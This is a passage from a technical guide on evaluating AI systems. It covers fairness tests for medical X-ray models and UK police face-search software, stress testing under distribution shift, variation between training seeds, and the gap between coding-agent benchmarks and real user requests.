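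### Medical models that were fair at one site

Yang and colleagues tested this problem on real medical images in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, later published in *Nature Medicine*). Image models can infer a patient's age, sex or race from a scan and use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Correcting for these shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the fairest models there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings. A developer who chooses the fairest model on the development test set may therefore not get the fairest one for the clinics that will use it.

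Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, looked for the causes of such failures in two medical applications. They used conditional independence tests, which check whether two things are still related once others are held fixed. In the X-ray example, an evaluator could check whether images from patients in the same group with the same diagnosis differ between the hospital and the clinics. If they do, a change in prevalence cannot be the whole explanation, and the evaluator can repeat the comparison within each scanner type.

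Some of the real shifts that Schrouff and colleagues found were more complex than researchers often assume, which matters because a remedy works only against certain kinds of shift. For example, reweighting patients to correct for a difference in prevalence does not correct for lower image quality. The tests also need many labelled patients from each group at both sites, and they can easily miss a real difference in a small sample.

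Other researchers have tried to improve the training data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) explores synthetic X-rays with content that developers can control closely. Such images could add examples of patients who are rare in an archive. A system trained on them would still need the same fairness test as any other, because synthetic images cannot show how the finished system performs on real patients at the clinics.

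### Deciding what counts as fair before the test

The evaluator should choose groups from the deployment population. A group that was rare at the hospital may be common at the clinics, and the hospital's fairness report may not cover it. The evaluator should also check combinations of groups, since a system can do well for women overall and for an ethnic group overall but badly for women in that ethnic group.

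Which error to compare first depends on the consequences of each. At the clinics, a missed case delays a sick patient's diagnosis, while a false alert mostly takes up the radiologist's time, so sensitivity should be compared first. If an alert led straight to an invasive test, false alerts would matter more.

The clinics then set the largest difference they will tolerate. They might require that sensitivity for the minority group be no more than 5 percentage points below that for other patients. The result depends on the 95% confidence interval for the difference:

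- if the whole interval is below 5 points, the system passes;
- if the whole interval is above 5 points, it fails;
- if the interval includes 5 points, the test is inconclusive.

Evaluators often treat a system as fair if the difference in its performance between groups is not statistically significant. An unfair system is then more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer patients, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a real difference.

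The report should give the result for every chosen group, with its interval and number of cases, including groups too small to support a conclusion. Among 20 comparisons, about one will look significant by chance even if no real differences exist, so a surprising gap is a reason to test that group again on new patients.

### How many patients a small group needs

To measure overall sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, the clinics needed about 9,300 consecutive patients, 186 of them ill. To measure it as precisely for the minority group, they would need 9,300 patients from that group alone. Because that group makes up 10% of all patients, the clinics would need about 93,000 consecutive patients, which would take nearly four years.

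The original sample of 9,300 would include about 19 ill minority patients. With a true sensitivity of 80.6%, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish a system that finds two-thirds of these patients from one that finds nearly all of them.

With 93,000 patients, the margin of error on the gap between the groups would still be about 5.9 points. The true gap is 6 points, so a typical interval would run from about 0 to 12. The clinics could be fairly sure that the minority group does worse, but not that the gap exceeds the 5 points they tolerate.

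False alarm rates are easier to compare because most patients are healthy. The roughly 911 healthy minority patients in the original sample are enough to estimate specificity to within 2.6 points.

The clinics have three ways to avoid sampling 93,000 patients. One is **targeted sampling**, which means selecting minority patients from the log until there are 9,300. This cuts the labelling by 90%. But the clinics see only 2,400 minority patients a year, so the sample would have to go back almost four years and would include images from scanners and software they no longer use.

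**Pooling** combines patients from several sites. Four clinic networks of the same size would together see about 9,600 minority patients in one year, about 192 of them ill. The pooled result describes each network only if the system performs similarly for these patients at every site. Each network should also report its own result, even with a wide margin of error, in case the system performs much worse there.

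A **model-based estimate** borrows information from other patients. If the system does equally well for both groups on each scanner type, everyone's portable images can help to estimate the minority group's sensitivity:

0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 80% = 80.6%

The margin from the original 9,300 patients would be about 7 points instead of 18. But the method assumes that sensitivity doesn't differ between the groups on the same scanner, which is one of the things a fairness test should check. If the system found only 70% of ill minority patients on portable images, their overall sensitivity would be 71%, but this method would estimate it at about 79%.

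Other models let groups differ but pull each small group's result towards the average. Suppose the system flags 15 of the 19 ill minority patients, or 79%, with a standard error of 9 points, and the evaluator expects groups to differ from the 86% average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The group's own result gets a weight of 5²/(5² + 9²), or 0.24, so the estimate is 84%. This estimate is more stable than 79%, but it hides most of the 7-point gap between the group's result and the average.

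If similar clinics run the same version of the system, they would do best to pool their patients and select minority patients from the pool. A model-based estimate can supplement the raw result for minority patients but should not replace it.

### Face searches on the UK Police National Database

British police use face-recognition software to identify people in images from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras. The software compares each image with about 19 million custody photographs, taken when police detained someone, and returns the most similar faces for trained staff to review. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police and other agencies run about 25,000 such searches a month.

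For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested Cognitec's facial recognition software on photographs of 401 volunteers. Its scientists built a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, it held no photograph of the volunteer, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false match.

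With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The last six columns give the share of searches that produced a false match when the database did not contain the person.

| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
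| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for all Black volunteers was 5.5%, which concealed the difference between 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The person at risk from a false match is someone in the database who becomes a suspect by mistake, and who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the unknown person in the image being searched. The false match does not directly harm that unknown person.

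Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but widened the gap between racial groups in missed matches. The software then found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black volunteers.

The figures for each group come from few people. The 9.9% rate for Black women is based on 60 volunteers, each photographed about ten times. If the roughly 590 searches were independent, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, but the National Physical Laboratory gives 2.6, because photographs of the same person tend to produce similar results. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 5% to 15%. For white women, the rate and its standard error are both 0.1%, so the widely reported ratio of almost 100 to 1 is much less certain than the existence of a large gap.

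The laboratory set no numerical limit on the difference it would tolerate. It counted a system as equitable if the groups did not differ, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if the difference had no real consequence for the people affected. The second criterion is too lenient for samples this small. At 0.90, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance about 5.1% of the time, just above the 5% limit for significance. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 14 percentage points, so the test gives little reason to treat the two rates as equal.

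### From the test database to police use

The even mix of groups made comparisons easier, but it does not match the people police search for. The laboratory therefore reweighted its results to match the mix of people arrested between 2020 and 2022. At a threshold of 0.70, this lowered the share of searches with a false match from 34% to 13%, even though no group's own rate changed. Black women made up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the false top matches. At 0.80, the same weighting gives an overall false-match rate of about 0.6%. A police force that saw only this overall rate would not know that the rate for Black women was 9.9%.

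The weighting did not change the database that the software searched. If the real database had the same mix as arrests, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women and about 13 million of white men, whereas the test database held 30,000 of each. More photographs mean more chances of a false match, so false match rates would probably rise for everyone, and possibly most for white men. The test therefore cannot show how large the gap is in police use. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks all forces in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of the list they search.

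Image quality also differed between the test and police use. The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, but police inspectors found that some staff had searched with images that were blurred or contained several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a Scottish review that judged a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for facial recognition. If image quality varies by group, the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller in use than in the test.

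Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. The chiefs reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. These percentages combine correct and false matches, so they do not show how many useful leads the police lost. The police would have had to check a sample of the lost matches to judge the trade-off.

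The Home Office and police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office did say that, at the operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches when that person was in the database. The laboratory's results show a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where false matches were most unequal.

### The Home Office's response

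The Home Office published the results in December 2025 and said the bias was confined to "a limited set of circumstances". It said officers check every potential match and must look for other evidence before acting. Police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only about a week before publication, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

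The laboratory had tested only the algorithm, not whether officers' checks caught its false matches. The inspectors' findings of November 2026 cast doubt on those checks. Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced government plans for a new law and an independent oversight body.

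The replacement, made by Idemia, did far better on the same photographs. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the system made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Differences between groups appeared outside that range. At 7727, for example, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

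A perfect score on clear photographs of 401 people is good evidence that the new algorithm is better, but weaker evidence that it is fair in police use. The test included only 60 Black women, so by the rule of three, up to about 5% of Black women could still get a false match on photographs like these. Blurred images may also need a different threshold, and the laboratory notes that police may have to adjust it to the images they use.

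Fairness results apply only to the version tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5, released in 2020, when Cognitec had reached version 5.9. The later version may be fairer, but the police would need to test it to find out.

### When group data are missing

Many organisations say they cannot run such tests because they do not know which groups people belong to. Patients may decline to state their ethnicity, or staff may guess it. Data protection law in the UK and the European Union can also hinder testing, because it treats ethnicity as especially sensitive and permits its use only on certain grounds.

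One of those grounds is explicit consent, which an evaluator needs only from the people in the test. The volunteers in the face-search study, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, gave informed consent and stated their own ethnicity. A data office at the Metropolitan Police kept the table linking their names to test identifiers. An evaluator can use the same arrangement to analyse results by group without knowing who anyone is.

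Volunteers are less useful for the X-ray system. Finding enough patients with the condition would require consent from thousands, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The clinics could instead ask all patients for their ethnicity at registration, explain why, and store the answers separately from the medical record.

If that is impossible, the clinics can compare results by traits they already record, such as age, sex, clinic and scanner type. Comparing clinics would reveal much of the gap in the X-ray example, which comes from where people live and which scanner their clinic has. But it would miss worse performance for one ethnic group on the same scanner.

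Some evaluators infer ethnicity from names or postcodes. This usually makes gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose the clinics put 10% of patients in the minority group this way, and 70% of those really belong to it. About 3.3% of the patients classed as "everyone else" then belong to the minority too. If these mistakes are unrelated to how well the system works, the true gap of 6 points will appear as

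(0.70 − 0.033) × 6 = 4 points

and a system that breaches the 5-point limit could seem to meet it. Inferring ethnicity also uses sensitive information without asking the patient, so it may raise the same legal problem.

Patients whose group is unknown should have their own row in the results, because people with incomplete records may also get worse images or less follow-up. The face-search study included 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity but did not report separate error rates for them, so it does not show how the software performs for those groups.

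## Testing robustness to conditions the sample may miss

The clinics' sample covers one year of patients, so it describes the scanners, staff and illnesses of that year. Rare conditions barely appear in it. If one image in 1,000 is badly underexposed, a sample of 9,300 will contain about nine such images, and at 2% prevalence there is an 83% chance that none of those nine patients is ill. Drawing more patients from the archive would not help with future conditions, such as a scanner that the clinics have yet to buy, because the archive has no images of them. To learn about rare or future conditions, the evaluator has to find or create suitable cases, which is known as stress testing.

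### Choosing tests from the hazards of the setting

A good starting point is the table that compares the development data with the deployment setting. For each line, the evaluator asks what might change while the system is in use. Purchase plans, software upgrade schedules and records of past faults will suggest most of the answers. The clinics might list these hazards:

| Hazard | Source of test cases |
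|---|---|
| A new scanner model | Images from another clinic that already owns one |
| Underexposed images | Several years of the archive, including images that staff rejected |
| A severe influenza season | Images from the worst recent winter |
| A blank field for the image's orientation | Stored images with that field deleted |
| An archive upgrade that compresses images | Stored images compressed with the new software |

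D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe three types of stress test. A stratified test compares results between slices of existing data, such as winter and summer. A shifted test scores the system on data from changed conditions, such as a new scanner. A contrastive test alters one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. They recommend designing tests for the particular application, because models that did well on one stress test often did no better than others on the next. (For a language model, the hazards also include prompts written to defeat its safeguards.)

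### Held-out data that become steadily harder

Developers can run some shifted tests on data they already have by changing how they split them. In staged testing, each stage holds out one more thing that the model could otherwise have become familiar with. For the X-ray system, the stages might be:

1. a random split, in which the test images share patients, scanners and years with the training images;
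2. new patients;
3. new patients on a scanner model that supplied no training images;
4. new patients and scanners at a hospital that supplied no training images;
5. all of these, in a later year.

The drop in score from one stage to the next estimates how much the added change reduces performance. The developer usually has to retrain the model for each stage so that the held-out data aren't used to build it. A buyer with a finished system can't retrain it, but can group its own cases by whether the vendor's training data included the scanner or period they came from.

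A score can also fall because the later data are harder for any model. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of software that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to separate. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar conditions, they trained a second model on data that included some of the test regions. It scored 63.3% on those regions, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without them. Both models were tested on the same task, so the gap of about 14 points came from unfamiliarity.

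### A positioning system in two mines

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) applied staged testing to a system that locates people underground, where satellite navigation does not work. Ore veins distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place. A smartphone records the field for up to 14 seconds as someone walks, and a neural network predicts which stretch of gallery they are in and which direction they are walking. The network chooses from 95 possible answers in a historic silver mine and 40 in a former uranium mine. Its score is its precision (positive predictive value) averaged over all the answers.

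In the silver mine, the team trained 112 configurations (combinations of inputs and settings) under three kinds of split. Median precision was 99.2% with a random split, 79.7% with a new phone and 53.2% with a new person and a new phone. The uranium mine showed the same pattern, with the best models scoring 99.9%, 82.6% and 61.1%.

Leakage explains part of the near-perfect first score. Platte and colleagues cut each walk into overlapping windows of up to 700 readings. Windows of 700 readings that start one reading apart share 699 of them, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. They therefore treat the random-split score as an upper limit and base no decision on it.

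They propose a decision rule for the later stages. The developer trains the chosen configuration many times and finds the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of the runs exceed. The system passes a stage if this quantile is more than *k* times the score of random guessing, where *k* depends on the application. They set *k* to 5 and 10 and applied the rule after the fact. With a new phone in the silver mine, the quantile was 94.9%, far above the stricter threshold of 10/95, or 10.5%.

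Using a low quantile guards against an unlucky training run, but a multiple of chance is a weak standard when there are 95 possible answers. A model that scores ten times chance is still wrong about nine times in ten, which would make it useless in a rescue. The clinics would do better to keep the minimums in their written claim, such as 75% sensitivity, because these are based on the harm a missed case causes.

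### The follow-up after 34 months

The team returned to the silver mine 34 months after the training recordings and tested the old models unchanged. They used a phone that was not yet on sale at the time of training. The models in the new-person stage had not been trained on any recordings from the person who carried it. Only part of the mine was open, so just 42 of the 95 possible answers could be correct.

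For the best type of input, the median precision of those models had been 65.6% when they were new. Scored on all 95 answers, it was now 18.7%, a fall of 47 points. Platte and colleagues divided the fall into three parts:

- **Closed galleries, 23.5 points.** Nobody could walk through 53 of the 95 stretches, so each counted as zero. On the 42 that remained, precision was 42.2%.
- **Neighbouring stretches, 21.4 points.** The original markers had gone, and the team had to reconstruct their positions from plans. Counting an adjacent stretch as correct raised precision to 63.6%.
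- **The remainder, 2.1 points.**

Random guessing would have produced about half of the gain from accepting neighbours, so blurred boundaries cannot explain all of it. The magnetic patterns may therefore account for more than 2 points of the loss. Platte and colleagues claim only that real change in the patterns accounts for at most about 23 points. The new phone's sensor may also have contributed to the loss.

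Scoring only the open galleries also failed to penalize answers that named closed ones, because precision for a location counts only the answers that name that location. One type of model scored 35.5% on this measure, slightly above another type's 34.0%, even though 41% of its answers named closed galleries. Its plain accuracy was 22.7%, compared with 31.2% for the other. The decision rule therefore also requires the share of answers naming closed galleries to stay below 27.9%, half the rate expected from guessing, in 95% of runs.

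The chosen configuration passed both parts of the rule, with a 5% quantile of 39.2% against a threshold of 23.8%. However, the evidence for this stage is thin because it comes from two walks by one person. Resampling the 42 locations moved the result by about 8 points either way, several times the spread between repeated trainings, and more trainings cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from which locations were sampled. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found the same for simulated agents that navigate small maps. With 64 test maps, no number of repeated trainings could bring the margin for one type of agent within 5 points on new maps. An evaluator making a claim about new scanners likewise needs images from more scanners.

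### Choosing a model by its development score

The random split was also a poor guide to which configuration would do best later. Platte and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The random split's ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with the ranking for a new phone and 0.30 with the ranking for a new person. Even this weak agreement came from 16 configurations that used only the overall strength of the field and failed everywhere. Without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11, while the correlation between the new-phone and new-person rankings was still 0.82.

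The phone's tilt shows how this can happen. In the uranium mine, adding tilt to one set of inputs raised precision by a median of 1 point on the random split, but lowered it by 20 points with a new phone and 17 with a new person. Tilt probably helps a model recognise a particular recording, which is useful only if the training data includes part of the same recording.

By contrast, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that ordinary accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy under shift for a wide range of models and datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

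The two findings are compatible if model quality varies greatly in one comparison but not in the other. Among the 83 mine configurations that scored above 95% on the random split, those with higher scores tended to score lower later. Developers can use a development score to eliminate poor models, but it may not distinguish between good ones, especially when leakage has inflated it.

The remedy is to choose between models using tuning data that contain a similar shift, such as images from a held-out hospital, and then test the chosen model on images from another hospital. Koh and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as choosing on familiar data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that choosing on familiar data worked better when datasets had fewer sources that differed more from one another, so the tuning data should contain a shift like the one the developer expects.

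### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Two models trained the same way can behave differently under conditions the test data doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the model's starting values, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

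Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed used in training. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on pixelated ones.

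Medical models showed the same effect. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In another experiment, the team altered hospital records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests not needed to diagnose kidney injury. Models had predicted kidney injury almost equally well on the original records, but they did worse and differed more on the altered ones. Two copies that differed only in random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients.

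Later studies confirm that such variation exists but report different amounts of it. Koh and colleagues did not find clearly more variation under real shifts. The standard deviation averaged 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 without it, excluding two datasets that they scored on small groups. They suggest that training on data from several sources may have limited the variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a much larger standard deviation, 28.8 points across ten seeds, for certified robustness, which requires a proof that small changes to an input cannot change the output.

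Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated medical imaging models whose scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With that much variation, a 1-point lead of one model over another was unreliable however large the test set, and a lead had to exceed 3 points to be convincing. They estimated the variation from small datasets, so the estimate may be too high for large ones.

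The mine study shows why an average over seeds is not enough. The team trained one configuration 77 times, and its mean precision of 32.5% was far above chance and easily passed a statistical test against it. But 34 of the runs collapsed and gave the same answer every time, while the other 43 scored between 6.7% and 74.6%. A developer who trained the model once would have had a 44% risk of getting a useless one. The 5% quantile revealed this problem because it was below chance.

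An evaluator needs at least 59 runs to set a lower limit for the 5% quantile with 95% confidence, unless they assume a shape for the distribution. The probability that 59 runs all score above the true quantile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the worst run can serve as the limit. For the mine system, 59 training runs would take 22 hours on a graphics processor. Even with enough runs, the 5% quantile can miss faults that occur in fewer than 5% of them. Another configuration did much worse than usual in 8 of 282 runs, or 2.8%. Its 5% quantile looked excellent, but a plot of every run would have shown the fault.

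Repeated training matters most to a developer who wants to make a claim about a method or who will retrain the system regularly. A clinic that buys one fixed version should run its stress tests on that version. If the vendor retrains the model, the clinic needs to repeat the tests, even if the new version has the same test score.

### Separating a broken pipeline from a changed population

Some hazards affect only the data that reach the model. If the clinics' archive starts to compress images, the patients and their diagnoses stay the same, so the evaluator can compress the stored images of the 186 ill patients in the sample and run the system on both versions. Suppose the system flags 152 patients on both versions, 8 only on the original, 3 only on the compressed one, and 23 on neither. Sensitivity falls from 86.0% to 83.3%, a drop of 2.7 points with a margin of error of 3.5 points. With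 two separate groups of 186 patients, the margin would be 7.3 points, because the groups would also differ by chance.

In practice, a pipeline may break while the population is changing too. Weighting old cases cannot correct for such a fault, as the music-streaming example showed. The remedy that Leest and colleagues propose, counterfactual model testing, treats the fault and the change in customers separately:

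1. Find the fault from the pipeline's own records, such as a log of failed database lookups.
2. Recreate it, at its current rate, in old data with known answers.
3. Weight the old cases to match the current population, using only fields that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered data and calculate its weighted score.

Repeating the calculation with one fault removed estimates how much performance a repair would recover.

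Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark, and on data about music subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. The population differences between places or periods were real, but the team added the missing values, out-of-date records and changed units or categories themselves. They could then score the same cases with and without each fault to find its true effect. The table shows how many points the F1 estimates were off by when values were missing.

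| Estimate allows for | TableShift | Music subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Changed population only | 3.8 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Fault only | 4.0 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| Both | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Estimates of a repair's benefit improved in every reported comparison when they allowed for the changed population as well as the fault. Allowing for both was usually best across the faults and performance measures, though not for the F1 score on loan defaults.

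A simulated 12-week run of the subscription model shows how an engineer might use the results. In week 6, lookups of customer profiles failed for many customers, but fixing them would have improved performance only a little. Fixing a less obvious error in payment types would have helped most. In week 9, the most valuable repair was correcting the monetary units, though a test that ignored the changed population would have made that repair look slightly harmful. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, which came from some change that it did not represent.

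The test conditions favoured the method, because Leest and colleagues invented the faults and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified each one correctly. When four faults occurred together and the method accounted for only some of them, its errors grew. The datasets were all tables with fairly simple pipelines, so the results may not carry over to images or long chains of software. The method has not yet been tested on real incidents in a working system.

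### Real changes and artificial ones

An evaluator can reproduce the effect of image compression exactly by using the same software as the deployed system. Changes in weather, light and disease are harder to imitate, so the WILDS benchmark uses real ones. In its tests, a tumour detector's accuracy fell from 93.2% at the hospitals that supplied its training data to 70.3% at a new hospital. The F1 score of a model that identifies animals in photographs fell from 47.0% to 31.0% with new cameras.

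These figures do not show how much performance a typical system loses, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out datasets where performance fell only modestly, including some that tested changes of period or product category in online reviews. They also found that changes can compound. A model that classifies land use from satellite images showed a performance gap between world regions only when the images also came from later years. An evaluator who tests a new scanner and a new season separately could miss a problem that arises only when both change.

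Artificial changes are cheaper, and researchers can vary their strength. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) warned that artificial changes do not always predict robustness to real ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, measured the relationship for models that label every part of a street scene. Average performance over 15 artificial distortions correlated at 0.76 with performance in real bad weather and darkness. The correlation was 0.87 for snow alone, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between altered brightness and real night scenes.

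Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial distortions are a reliable proxy overall. They are reliable for roughly comparing models, but not for testing a particular hazard such as fog. A correlation also doesn't show how well the models will perform, since every model could do far worse in real fog than in artificial fog and still keep its rank. The clinics could darken ordinary X-rays to find the point at which the system starts to fail, but they should confirm the result on X-rays that really were underexposed.

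### Reporting stress tests separately

The evaluator decides how many stress cases to include, regardless of how often they occur, so adding them to the main sample would make the overall result arbitrary. Suppose the X-ray system flags 160 of the 186 ill patients in the main sample, or 86%, but only half of ill patients with underexposed images. Adding 40 of these patients would lower overall sensitivity to 80%, while adding 200 would lower the same system's sensitivity to 67%, below the clinics' 75% minimum.

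The stress results therefore need their own table, with the number of cases, the limit set beforehand and the action that follows. For the clinics it might read:

| Condition | Ill patients tested | Result | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposed images | 40 | Sensitivity 50% (interval 35% to 65%) | At least 70% | Failed: staff retake the image or send it straight to the radiologist |
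| Compressed images | 186, each tested both ways | Sensitivity falls by 2.7 points (interval −0.8 to 6.2) | Fall of no more than 5 points | Inconclusive: test more patients before the upgrade |
| Blank orientation field | 186 | Software rejects every image and warns staff | No image processed without a warning | Passed |
| New scanner model | 0 | Not tested | At least 75% sensitivity | Do not use until tested |

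The row for the new scanner matters because a reader might otherwise assume that the system had passed.

If the clinics later learn how common a condition is, they can add it to the forecast. For example, if 2% of ill patients had underexposed images, sensitivity would fall from 86% to about 85%. If the clinics don't know the frequency, they can calculate how common the condition would have to be for sensitivity to fall to the minimum. Here, sensitivity would drop to 75% only if about 31% of ill patients had underexposed images.

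This calculation can make a serious hazard look harmless if its failures happen all at once. Underexposed images are scattered through the year, and the radiologist still reads each one by the next day, but a faulty software update could stop every alert at every clinic on the same morning. One such day would lower average sensitivity for the year by less than a third of a percentage point, so the clinics should set a separate limit for that failure and decide in advance how staff would notice it.

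## Matching language model tests to real requests

The X-ray system takes only images, so an evaluator can describe most of its inputs by listing patients, scanners and seasons. A language model's inputs are harder to describe because it takes any text, and two people who want the same thing may type very different requests. Suppose the clinics also buy an assistant built on a language model, which staff use to ask about patients' X-ray reports. The vendor quotes its score on a public benchmark of medical exam questions. That score indicates how well the assistant will work at the clinics only if the benchmark matches the staff's requests in five respects.

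| | Benchmark of exam questions | Requests at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a diagnosis from four options | Summarise a report, find an old image, draft a letter |
| Wording | Complete, edited sentences | "prev cxr for this pt??" |
| Information supplied | Every fact the answer requires | Often just a name, with the rest in the patient's record |
| Surrounding tools | None | A search of the clinics' records |
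| Standard of success | The answer matches a key | A nurse or doctor can use the answer without correcting it |

A mismatch in one row can change the results even if the other four rows match. To measure its effect, an evaluator can vary that row and hold the others fixed. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does this for tools by running the same benchmark prompts with search on and off, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from the questions.

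### Bare requests to coding agents

Some of the most detailed evidence on wording and information comes from coding agents, which are language models that read and edit a software project on their own. Developers often report an agent's score on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks. In each task, the agent receives an issue, a report filed about a bug or missing feature in a real project. The agent changes the code, and automated tests check the result.

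In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared these issues with what people type to coding agents. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. They took the first request from each session and kept 718 that a person had written to ask for a bug fix or a new feature. A language model then sorted the contents of each request into categories.

Of the 718 requests, 88% gave only the problem, sometimes with miscellaneous details such as a link. The same was true of only 7% of the 1,229 problems in two SWE-bench collections, Verified and Pro. The table shows how often each other kind of information appeared.

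| Information | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The style differed too. People wrote 87% of the real requests casually, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

Reweighting the benchmark would not solve this. About 83 bare problems would have to represent 88% of requests, and the effective sample size would fall from 1,229 to about 107. Those 83 might also be unusually simple tasks, which need little explanation.

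Kim and colleagues instead made several versions of each task:

1. They selected problems that contained every category of information. For 101 bug reports that lacked only the software environment, they added it from the task's own files.
2. A language model assigned each sentence of the issue to a category without rewriting it.
3. The model then rephrased the sentences as casual instructions, leaving code and error messages alone.
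4. The team combined the categories into fuller and barer versions of the request.

After quality checks, 381 tasks remained: 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. Every version of a task used the same starting code and tests, so any difference in success between versions had to come from the request or from chance. For the main comparison, the team used one version of each task, chosen so that the mix of versions matched the mix of real requests. About 73% of these versions stated only the problem, and the rest added miscellaneous detail.

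Seven models attempted both the original issues and the realistic requests, three times each and with the same basic tools.

| Model | Solved with original issue | Solved with realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
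| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average drop was 6.4 points. It was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points).

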